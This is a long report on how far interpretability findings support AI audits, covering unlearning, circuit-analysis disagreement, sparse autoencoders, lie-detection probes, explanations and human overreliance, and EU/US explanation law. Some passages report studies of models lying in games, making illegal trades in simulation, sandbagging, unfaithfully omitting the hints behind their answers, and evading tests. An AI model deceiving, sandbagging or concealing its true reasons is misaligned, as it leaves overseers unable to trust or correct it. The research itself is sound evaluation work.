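Internal evidence helped explain why knowledge that remains in the models doesn't appear in their answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that scrambles later computation. In others, the right answer seems to emerge partway through the network, and the last layers then suppress it. One of the models has about 460,000 neurons, according to 凤凰网. In several, resetting only a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the right answers rank first again. So few neurons are unlikely to contain all those facts, which suggests that the facts had remained elsewhere in the network. For two other unlearning methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of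 questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

*Erase or Hide?* reached a similar conclusion, finding that widely used unlearning methods create neurons that suppress knowledge without erasing it. But *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) used a different internal measurement and classed two unlearning methods as real erasure. One of them was NPO, which 凤凰网 lists among the methods that only block the answer near the output.

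The studies may disagree partly because they define erasure differently, and they may also have used different versions of the methods. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* treats knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back while the weights stay the same, and accepts that a little retraining may restore some of it. For a model that people can use only through the developer's interface, a block that no prompt can get past may be good enough. It is much weaker protection once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model or reset the neurons that suppress the knowledge.

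## How far internal findings can be relied on

Researchers who looked inside models after unlearning disagreed about whether the dangerous knowledge was gone. Scientists can live with such a disagreement for years, but a bank that hires two auditors to examine one model needs them to reach the same conclusion. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that they could not have been compared directly because their methods differed.

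### One model, thousands of defensible analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often such disagreements could arise when analysts look for circuits. It used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a task that researchers know well. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Searching for the circuit behind this behaviour involves several choices. Mahale varied seven of them, using only options from published software.

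| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to score the importance of each connection | 7 |
| What to put in place of a disabled part | 7 |
| How to corrupt the prompts used for comparison | 4 |
| How to measure the circuit's performance | 4 |
| Where to set the threshold that decides the circuit's size | 3 |
| How to word the prompts | 2 |
| Which random seed selects the prompts | 5 |

Some combinations would have duplicated others, and one scoring method crashed every time. That left 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 found a circuit that passed the threshold.

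A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. It said whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or widely distributed. The flip rate *F* is the probability that two different analyses lead to different statements:

*F* = 1 − (the sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all statements) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

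Here *N* is the number of analyses and *n* is the number that produced a given statement. Suppose four of ten analyses point to the early layers, three to the middle layers and three to the late ones. The sum is 12 + 6 + 6 = 24, so *F* is 1 − 24/90, or 73%.

Mahale's analyses conflicted about as often as these ten analysts' did, with a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common conclusion, reached in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from a distributed mechanism in the early layers. The second most common, reached in 28.5%, was that it came from a sparse mechanism in the late layers.

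The circuits themselves also had little in common. The median pair shared 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit. At that rate, two circuits of 200 connections each would share about 15, whereas two random circuits of that size would share about one.

Different circuits might still do the same job, so Mahale checked which prompts each one got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but chance would produce almost all of this agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

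A regulator might hope to remove the disagreement by prescribing some of the settings. Mahale calculated how much would remain.

| What the analyses have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random seed | 73.1% |
| The wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| What replaces a disabled part | 70.1% |
| The measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with statements that mention only the layers | 27.1% |

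Even with the last control, disagreement exceeded the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. The controls also show that a regulator could easily standardise the wrong setting. The measure of performance affected the statements most but explained only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size.

The search for circuits found some real structure, since among circuits of equal size, the full statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

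A competent auditor would report only some of the 7,561 circuits, however. A third of them each contained only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time. Another 2,692 circuits each had 5,000 connections or more, and all of these led to the same statement. That agreement means little, because random circuits of that size also agree, since each includes every component of the model. An auditor would want a small, accurate circuit, and the overall flip rate doesn't show how often two such circuits would disagree.

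The study covers one task and one very small model, and Mahale had not yet run a planned replication on another small model, Pythia-160m. The 73% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often two auditors would disagree about a current model, but it is still a good reason to reject a filing that presents one circuit without showing what other reasonable settings would have produced.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

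Two auditors who each train a sparse autoencoder may also get different evidence. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can perform similarly while learning different features. In 2025, several teams found that simpler methods did as well as sparse autoencoders or better, which raises doubts about how useful either set of features would be.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they chose the best of several ordinary classifiers that use a model's activations. They then added classifiers that use sparse autoencoder features and chose again. The added classifiers were chosen for 14 tasks, but average performance on unseen examples fell slightly.

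The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured readable features, by using very few examples, making one category rare, corrupting some of the labels, or testing on a different kind of text. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare against.

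Google DeepMind's team reported a similar failure that spring. It tried to detect harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) of a kind absent from training. Linear probes did this surprisingly well, and classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse. Marks, who worked on the 2025 auditing game, replied that even a perfect autoencoder might not have produced a better classifier. He also argued that a probe isn't an interpretability method if people only use it to sort inputs and never study the direction it has found. On that view, the success of probes is evidence that reading activations is useful, but little evidence that understanding them is.

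Marks expects interpretability to help most when nobody has data that separates two possible mechanisms. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it thinks the user believes. If the two match in every available example, no one can train a probe to distinguish them, but someone who can read the model's features might be able to tell which one it is reporting.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the usual tests can show that an autoencoder has found real features. The researchers invented 3,200 features, mixed them into artificial activations, and trained four types of autoencoder on the result. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mainly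 recovered the most common features, which is a problem for an auditor looking for something that a model rarely does.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, while forcing each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point. The labels for these features were almost as accurate as those for normal ones, scoring 0.88 against 0.90, and the features worked about as well for editing facts in the model.

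This result is less damaging than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A direction that meets this threshold can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to its starting point. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

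*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined six of these tests and found that two should not be used. At some settings, autoencoders scored lower on those two the longer they had trained. When Chanin compared four similar autoencoders, on several of the measures a different one scored best with each of three random seeds. Developers' claims to have improved on the autoencoders of 2025 therefore need careful checking. The most reliable test was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, which makes their negative result harder to dismiss. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also found that ordinary probes beat autoencoders on artificial data with known features, so noisy tests on language models cannot fully explain the negative result.

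### Features labelled "deception"

An auditor might search the labels of an autoencoder's features for the word "deception" and check whether any matching features are active. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *The Secret Agenda*, using a party game in which a player could win by lying about which side they were on. All 38 models lied at least once. For one model, they examined features that an automatic system had labelled with phrases such as "deception and betrayal", and most stayed inactive during the lies.

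DeLeeuw and colleagues turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model went on lying, although the same technique stopped it from mentioning bananas. A likely reason the lying continued is that a feature labelled from stories about betrayal may play no part when the model itself lies. The researchers call their results preliminary, and they ran as few as two trials on some models.

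Analysis without labels was more successful. In a simulation of insider trading, the overall pattern of features distinguished answers in which the model made the illegal trade from those in which it refused. But the features that differed most were about securities regulation and trading, so they may reflect the subject of the answer rather than its dishonesty.

By July 2026, autoencoder features no longer looked clearly worse than ordinary activations for detecting lies, but neither worked well on kinds of lie missing from the training examples. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other types of lie. On Gemma 2 27B, the AUROCs of simple probes using autoencoder features and those using ordinary activations differed by at most 0.05. For three of the four types, both scored close to or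 below 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

In one test on another model, Mistral Small 3.1, a simple probe trained on other kinds of lies did much worse than guessing when the model falsely denied knowing something dangerous. Its AUROC was about 0.14, meaning it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than these lies. A probe trained on lies of this type, reading activations after a follow-up question, reached about 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these lies, but the direction the first probe had learned pointed the wrong way. An auditor who had tested that probe only on familiar lies would have had no warning of this failure.

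### From detecting an error to correcting it

Even when two auditors agree on a finding, the developer may not be able to do much with it. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 400 medical cases, 144 of which were urgent. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the urgent cases (45%) in its answers, but a linear probe on its activations distinguished urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

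That figure is too high, or at least hard to interpret. An AUROC measures how well a probe ranks pairs of cases, while the 45% is the share of urgent cases the model caught, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. The researchers also judged the answers by keyword search. A better search raised the model's score from 45% to 73%, which would reduce the gap to 25 points on the same calculation.

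The probe's task may also have been easier than it looks. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were urgent. The other 200 were real patient messages, of which only 12 were urgent. A probe that detected only the source of a case would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

Basu and colleagues then tried to make models act on the information. They used Qwen and Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model, which routes its computation through concepts that people have named.

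| Method | Missed urgent cases corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing urgent-case concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising sparse autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching in Qwen, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering Qwen towards correct detections, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

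The best method corrected about a quarter of the errors. The real rate is uncertain, because the better keyword search implies that Qwen had recognised about 40 of the 79 cases it seemed to miss. This was also not a fair test of the autoencoder, because the researchers trained it on activations from only these 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its features were active at once. Still, nothing in the table suggests that developers can dependably correct a model's answers by finding information inside it.

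A hospital could use the probe without correcting the model. Basu and colleagues suggest running it as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. The probe would only need to work on new patients, which someone would have to test, and raise a tolerable number of false alarms.

Steering has also done poorly at controlling ordinary answers. Konrad and colleagues note that prompting and fine-tuning both beat steering with sparse autoencoders on *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares ways of getting a model to work a chosen concept into its responses. Jørgensen and Hansen describe their paper *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) as a partial rebuttal. Their autoencoder features came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, once they had used labelled examples to select and name the features.

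The rebuttal suggests that AxBench's original comparison used badly chosen features. But needing labelled examples removes much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, which were supposed to find concepts that nobody had specified. A developer who can get the same result by writing an instruction has little reason to steer the model, though auditors sometimes have one. When Anthropic's researchers wanted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop suspecting that it was being tested, telling it that it was not might well have made it more suspicious.

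### Making findings easier to check

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose that interpretability findings should meet three scientific standards before anyone uses them to evaluate a model. A finding should be falsifiable, so that some experiment could prove it wrong, and reproducible, so that repeated analyses identify the same mechanism. It should also predict what the model will do in new situations.

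Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor". A neuron causes the masculine form, and in the training data the doctors and the men are the same people. The neuron might detect doctors, which would be evidence of bias, or just men. Both explanations fit the data, and any number of auditors could reproduce either. But they make different predictions about sentences in which the doctor is a woman, so testing such sentences would show which is correct.

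Lee and colleagues rate four kinds of method, including attention maps, which show the words that a model's attention heads draw on.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |

No method meets all three standards. The "yes" for probes needs qualifying, because Moustafa and colleagues found that the choice of lies used to train a probe can greatly change what it detects. Two auditors can expect the same result only if they first agree on the training data. Lee and colleagues do not rate circuits. Circuits are falsifiable, because patching can prove a proposed circuit wrong, but Mahale's results are strong evidence against their reproducibility.

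In *Position* (2026), Lin and Liu ask researchers to state the assumptions under which their evidence would single out one cause. They found no section devoted to this in any of the ten interpretability papers they examined, or in a second check of 30 papers. Under their proposal, an auditor who says a circuit causes a behaviour would also have to explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

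Written disclosure helps only if the experiments are sound. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that checks interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. In 30 pieces of work by people and AI agents, the system found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. A regulator who receives only a written account of an internal audit could easily miss similar problems.

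In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform where researchers could add replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a study at any time, going beyond a single review. Much of this material is currently scattered across forum threads and chat servers. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as repeating an analysis on a randomised model to check that the effect disappears. The platform would also record which claims depend on which others, so that people could see what else is in doubt when one fails.

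Medicine has something similar in GRADE, a framework for rating the certainty of clinical evidence. Lan and colleagues warn against using their guidelines as a checklist that makes weak studies look rigorous. The platform would also depend on volunteers and would do little for findings about models that outsiders cannot examine.

Mahale proposes a numerical rule that regulators could apply to a single filing. The company lists every analytic setting that a competent analyst could defend, runs the analysis with each one, and reports the share that supports the most common conclusion. If the regulator tolerates 20% disagreement, that share must be at least 80%. The circuits for GPT-2 small reached only 41%. Even the simplest statement for a member of the public, with just two possible versions, fell short, at 73%.

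This rule spares the regulator from deciding which settings are correct. But the company could make agreement look higher by listing only settings that give similar results, so someone independent should approve the list. The rule also checks only whether results agree, not whether they are true, as the very large circuits in Mahale's study show.

Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence, because they are less likely to share a mistake. Lee and colleagues expect sound explanations of the same behaviour to share some findings, even if the methods emphasise different parts of the model. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating methods jointly for stability, completeness, causal validity and two other qualities, because researchers currently use measures they cannot compare.

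Chanin's results suggest that different tests agree more about large differences between autoencoders than about small ones. The tests ranked very different autoencoders in a moderately similar order, with a correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for similar autoencoders. Methods that start from the same activations or training examples can also share an error, so the best confirmation comes from outside the model. Anthropic had this kind of confirmation when it traced Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training examples that anyone with the data could read.

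### Behavioural tests under the same demands

Auditors who test behaviour must also choose wordings, tools and scoring rules, and their results vary too. Rewording harmful requests changed the safety scores in Stanovsky and colleagues' experiment, and Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agents did much better with a helper model than without one.

The scoring method can matter as much as the test itself. Suppose a hospital requires a model to recognise 60% of urgent cases. Qwen would fail with Basu and colleagues' first keyword search, at 45%, and pass with their second, at 73%, although its answers are the same. Using human judges doesn't remove the problem, because training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to them, according to research that Konrad and colleagues cite.

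Behavioural tests would not meet all of Lee and colleagues' standards either. The claim "This model refuses 98% of dangerous requests" is falsifiable, and an auditor with the same prompts, settings and scoring rule should get nearly the same figure. It is much less certain that the figure predicts behaviour in real use, especially if the model recognises tests. A fair comparison with circuits would apply Mahale's procedure to a behavioural test, running it with every defensible choice of wording, tool and scoring rule and counting how often a pass became a fail.

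Disagreements about behaviour are usually easier to resolve than disagreements about internal mechanisms. If two auditors report different scores for Qwen's medical answers, a doctor can read the answers and decide which scoring rule was right. Auditors who attribute a behaviour to different layers have no such record to check, so they need to design an experiment for which their explanations predict different results. Behavioural auditors lose this advantage when they try to explain why a model behaved as it did.

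## Do explanations lead people to trust AI systems correctly?

A finding about a model's internals can mislead the people who act on it, even when two auditors agree on the finding. A loan officer who reads why the bank's AI agent recommends refusing a loan may become more willing to follow the agent without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is a willingness to depend on something one can't fully check, and reliance is acting on that willingness, for example by accepting a recommendation. Trust is warranted if it matches how reliable the system is, but people can misjudge how trustworthy an AI system is (Pfeuffer, 2026).

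Suppose the agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and the loan officer accepts 70 of them.

| | She accepts | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right recommendations | 60 | 20 (underreliance) |
| 20 wrong recommendations | 10 (overreliance) | 10 |

She makes 60 + 10 = 70 correct decisions, ten fewer than if she had accepted everything. Suppose explanations lead her to accept eight more of the right recommendations and two more of the wrong ones. She then makes 76 correct decisions, although her acceptance rate has risen by ten percentage points for both kinds and she is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If the agent were right 40 times in 100, the same ten-point rise would gain her four correct decisions and lose her six. Reporting only accuracy can therefore make more frequent acceptance look like better judgement.

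### An experiment with apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, none of them chosen for expertise. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw only the formula's predictions, while others saw the same predictions and how the formula worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom.

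In the first experiment, people who saw a formula with just two factors were better at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula greatly overvalued. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

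A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's errors. The fourth experiment tested whether the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. The formula again made people worse at correcting errors, but this effect largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

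These experiments show that transparency can make people worse at catching errors, even when the explanation is completely accurate. They covered only one very simple model and one task, so the effect may not hold for other models or tasks.

### Newer experiments

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw its overall advice. Some also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications, and some saw written explanations.

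| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Advice, separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

People with the extra information made more correct decisions because they agreed with the system more often, but they caught fewer of its errors. They would have made even more correct decisions by accepting all of its advice. Error-catching fell less with the written explanations than with the separate assessments. With explanations, people followed correct advice more often, and the share of wrong advice they rejected fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance.

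Showing people the separate assessments did the most harm when the assessments agreed. Seeing that the photographs and the specifications pointed to the same conclusion reduced the share of errors people caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right, and both assessments came from the same model.

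Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and much of the increase across the explanation groups came from following wrong predictions. This happened even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

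Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 27 articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, gives a better idea of the usual effect. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People who received AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations. In the used-car experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 would be about one percentage point.

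Even that average may be too high, because Haag found a gain of 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.28 in studies with a high risk. No type of explanation clearly did better than the others. The average combines some helpful explanations with some harmful ones, so a hospital or bank would have to test the explanations it uses.

Explanations have a more visible effect on how much people say they trust a system. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to charts explaining a model's decisions raised stated trust in all seven scenarios, significantly in six. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, also found a correlation between explainability and trust, though it varied widely between studies. Neither result shows that the added trust was warranted. Researchers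 often measure trust without measuring reliance. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and two that measured reliance.

Some kinds of help reduce overreliance. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people who received a partial explanation and had to work out the rest were less likely to accept wrong solutions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and contradictions within wrong explanations were associated with less overreliance. Sources and contradictions give people a way to check the answer itself. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which three other interventions reduced overreliance in some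 cases without generally improving people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

### Convincing explanations that carry no information

An explanation should raise someone's confidence in an answer only if it is more likely to accompany a right answer than a wrong one. In terms of odds:

odds of being right after reading = odds before × (chance of such an explanation if right / chance of such an explanation if wrong)

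If an agent is right 75% of the time, the odds that a given answer is right are 3 to 1. Suppose it produces a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The odds should then stay at 3 to 1 however good the explanation sounds. If only 60% of wrong answers came with a convincing explanation, seeing one would raise the odds to 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83%. A reader who sees one explanation at a time can't tell which case applies, and may be impressed either way.

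Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and others tested several methods of making them. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed. Some maps did, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers, because the method mostly picked out edges. Someone who saw the outline of a bird highlighted would probably have found the map convincing, although it would have looked much the same for a network that could no longer recognise birds.

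A developer can also make an explanation misleading on purpose. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) showed that a little further training could drastically change such explanations with hardly any loss of model accuracy. The paper describes a hypothetical developer who finds that an income-prediction model is biased and retrains it to hide the bias from a regulator. The regulator would be unable to detect this without the original model or the training data.

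Language models can write a plausible argument for almost any answer. In Marusich and colleagues' preparatory work, GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three style instructions in 111 of 116 cases, so the force of its argument depended largely on the instruction and was little guide to whether the prediction was right. Marusich and colleagues did not test whether the explanations were faithful to the model's computation. Young did, using planted hints, and found that models often didn't mention in their reasoning the hint that had changed their answer. Suppose a note from the branch manager leads the bank's agent to approve a loan, but the agent's explanation mentions only income. A loan officer who checks the income figures will find nothing wrong, and will have more confidence in a decision that the figures didn't cause.

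Participants in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) said they used a model's stated reasons mainly to check its outputs and decide how far to trust it. Unfaithful reasons are most harmful when people use them this way.

Circuits may have a similar weakness, in addition to the disagreements between different analyses. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that many circuits that closely reproduce a model's correct answers miss most of its errors. A regulator who studied such a circuit would understand the model's correct answers better than its errors, where supervision is needed most.

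### Test scores, track records and certificates

A test score describes a system's average performance, so it can help a bank decide whether to use an agent, but it doesn't help a loan officer decide which of the agent's recommendations to doubt. Even so, in experiments that Ming Yin and two co-authors reported in 2019, laypeople's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. The observed accuracy could also change how much the stated accuracy mattered.

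A confidence score for each recommendation is more useful than an explanation if the score is well calibrated, meaning that the system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with AI advice, and well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. Marusich and colleagues also cite their own earlier finding that people made better decisions with information about uncertainty than with a prediction alone. Unlike most explanations, a calibrated score is consistently higher when the advice is more likely to be right. But someone has to check the calibration, and it may not last if the applicants change.

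Researchers have rarely tested how seeing an AI system's track record affects people's reliance on it. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), only 10 of 74 studies of people working with AI included conditions in which participants learned how their decisions turned out. None compared people who received this feedback with people who didn't. The evidence therefore can't show whether a loan officer who had seen a year of repayments would rely on the agent more sensibly than one who hadn't.

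Certificates can raise trust without giving users anything to check. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments that a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy increased people's stated trust in the system and their intention to use it. Labels that listed the principles behind the certificate had a stronger effect. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust unlabelled ones less, which would be a mistake if a good system was unlabelled only because its makers had not applied.

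Other results are less consistent. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found stronger effects when the stakes were high, whereas de Almeida and colleagues found effects at both high and low stakes. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites earlier work in which AI certification labels had no effect on trust. De Almeida and colleagues also measured attitudes and intentions, not whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. The label is the same on every recommendation, so the added trust is warranted only if the certifier was right about the system. A certificate based on weak evidence is particularly risky because the people who rely on it can't see how weak the evidence was.

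### From lay users to auditors

Most participants in these experiments made a series of quick decisions about individual cases. An auditor may spend weeks on one decision about a whole system, and can run further tests when something looks wrong.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations failed to help people catch errors because they described how the system had reached its advice without adding any evidence about the car. An auditor, however, is judging the system itself, so how it reaches its answers is relevant evidence. The poor results for lay users are therefore a good reason not to expect explanations to make loan officers better at supervising AI systems, but a much weaker reason to withhold internal evidence from auditors.

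Experts could make some of the same mistakes. Auditors might treat agreement between two internal methods as confirmation even when the methods share a source of error. Knowledge of the subject may help. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice. But in a field experiment described by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other evaluators screened entries to a health competition, some of them with recommendations and reasons from GPT-4. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, which appears to describe the same research, reports that the reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including some that were wrong. Neither account shows separately how the experts behaved.

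There seems to be no published experiment in which auditors or regulators judged the same models with and without internal evidence. *DECODE* (2026) comes fairly close. In its case studies, three experts used a visual tool to find out why automated interpretations had failed, but the study didn't test whether good interpretations improved their decisions about a model. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the investigators relied too little on the probes that were right about the model Cedar, but one team's mistake can't show how often experts would make it. A proper experiment would give auditors files on models with known flaws, with correct internal findings in some files and misleading ones in others, and count how many of the models they approved with each kind of finding.

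The apartment experiments include a small example of experts using internal evidence. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that their formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. They could therefore predict which apartments it would overvalue, and they used this to design the test that many participants failed even though they could see the same formula.

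## What laws and regulators accept as evidence

A person refused a loan needs a different explanation from an official worried about a dangerous model, and the law mostly deals with the two needs separately. It requires decisions about individuals to come with reasons that people can understand and contest, while its oversight of the most capable general-purpose models relies mainly on developers' own tests and risk reports. Since July 2026, however, the European Commission has had detailed rules for demanding access to these models' internals.

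### One refused loan

Suppose the bank lends in Ireland and the United States, and refuses the same application in both countries. For this loan it uses an old points system, which approves anyone with at least 110 points.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average for people who only just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | −15 |
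| Income | 30 | 32 | −2 |
| Savings | 15 | 12 | +3 |
| Total | 75 | 114 | −39 |

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles the applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The bank can't just tell her that her score was too low. The regulation's official commentary lets a lender find the reasons by comparing her points with the average for people who only just passed, so the bank would name her repayment record and her time in her current job. These must be the actual reasons, but the bank doesn't have to explain how or why they counted against her.

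The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It said that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not easily understand it, but that it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result.

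The bank can work this out from the table. The applicant would have had 100 points with an average repayment record, 90 with an average time in her job, and 115 with both. The bank could therefore tell her that she would have got the loan with both changes, but not with only one.

The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold part of the explanation as a trade secret has to show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The authority or court may therefore see information that the applicant does not.

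The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. Under Article 86, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, an organisation that uses certain high-risk systems must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer had refused the application on the AI agent's advice, the bank would have to explain what the agent contributed and which facts counted. The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that these explanations must let people challenge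 a decision effectively.

None of these rules requires a mechanistic account, and a circuit diagram would probably fail the Court of Justice's test for the same reason as a complex formula. But the rules do require the true reasons for a decision, which are harder to establish when the bank replaces its points system with an agent. The agent has no table of points, and its own explanation may leave out the real cause. The law lets the bank choose how to check. It can resubmit an altered application, but internal evidence could help when it can't easily change one factor without changing others, for example if it suspects that the agent infers an applicant's nationality from the wording of a letter.

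### What the agent's developer must document

The AI Act also regulates what the developer of a high-risk system must tell the organisations that use it. Credit assessment is a high-risk use, but these rules don't apply to it yet. A 2026 amendment moved the starting date for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

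| Provision | Who uses the information | Behavioural evidence | Closest it comes to internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The bank | Tested accuracy and known limits | Information that helps to explain an output, "where applicable" |
| Article 14 | The loan officer | Anomalies noticed during use | Being able to interpret outputs with the tools available |
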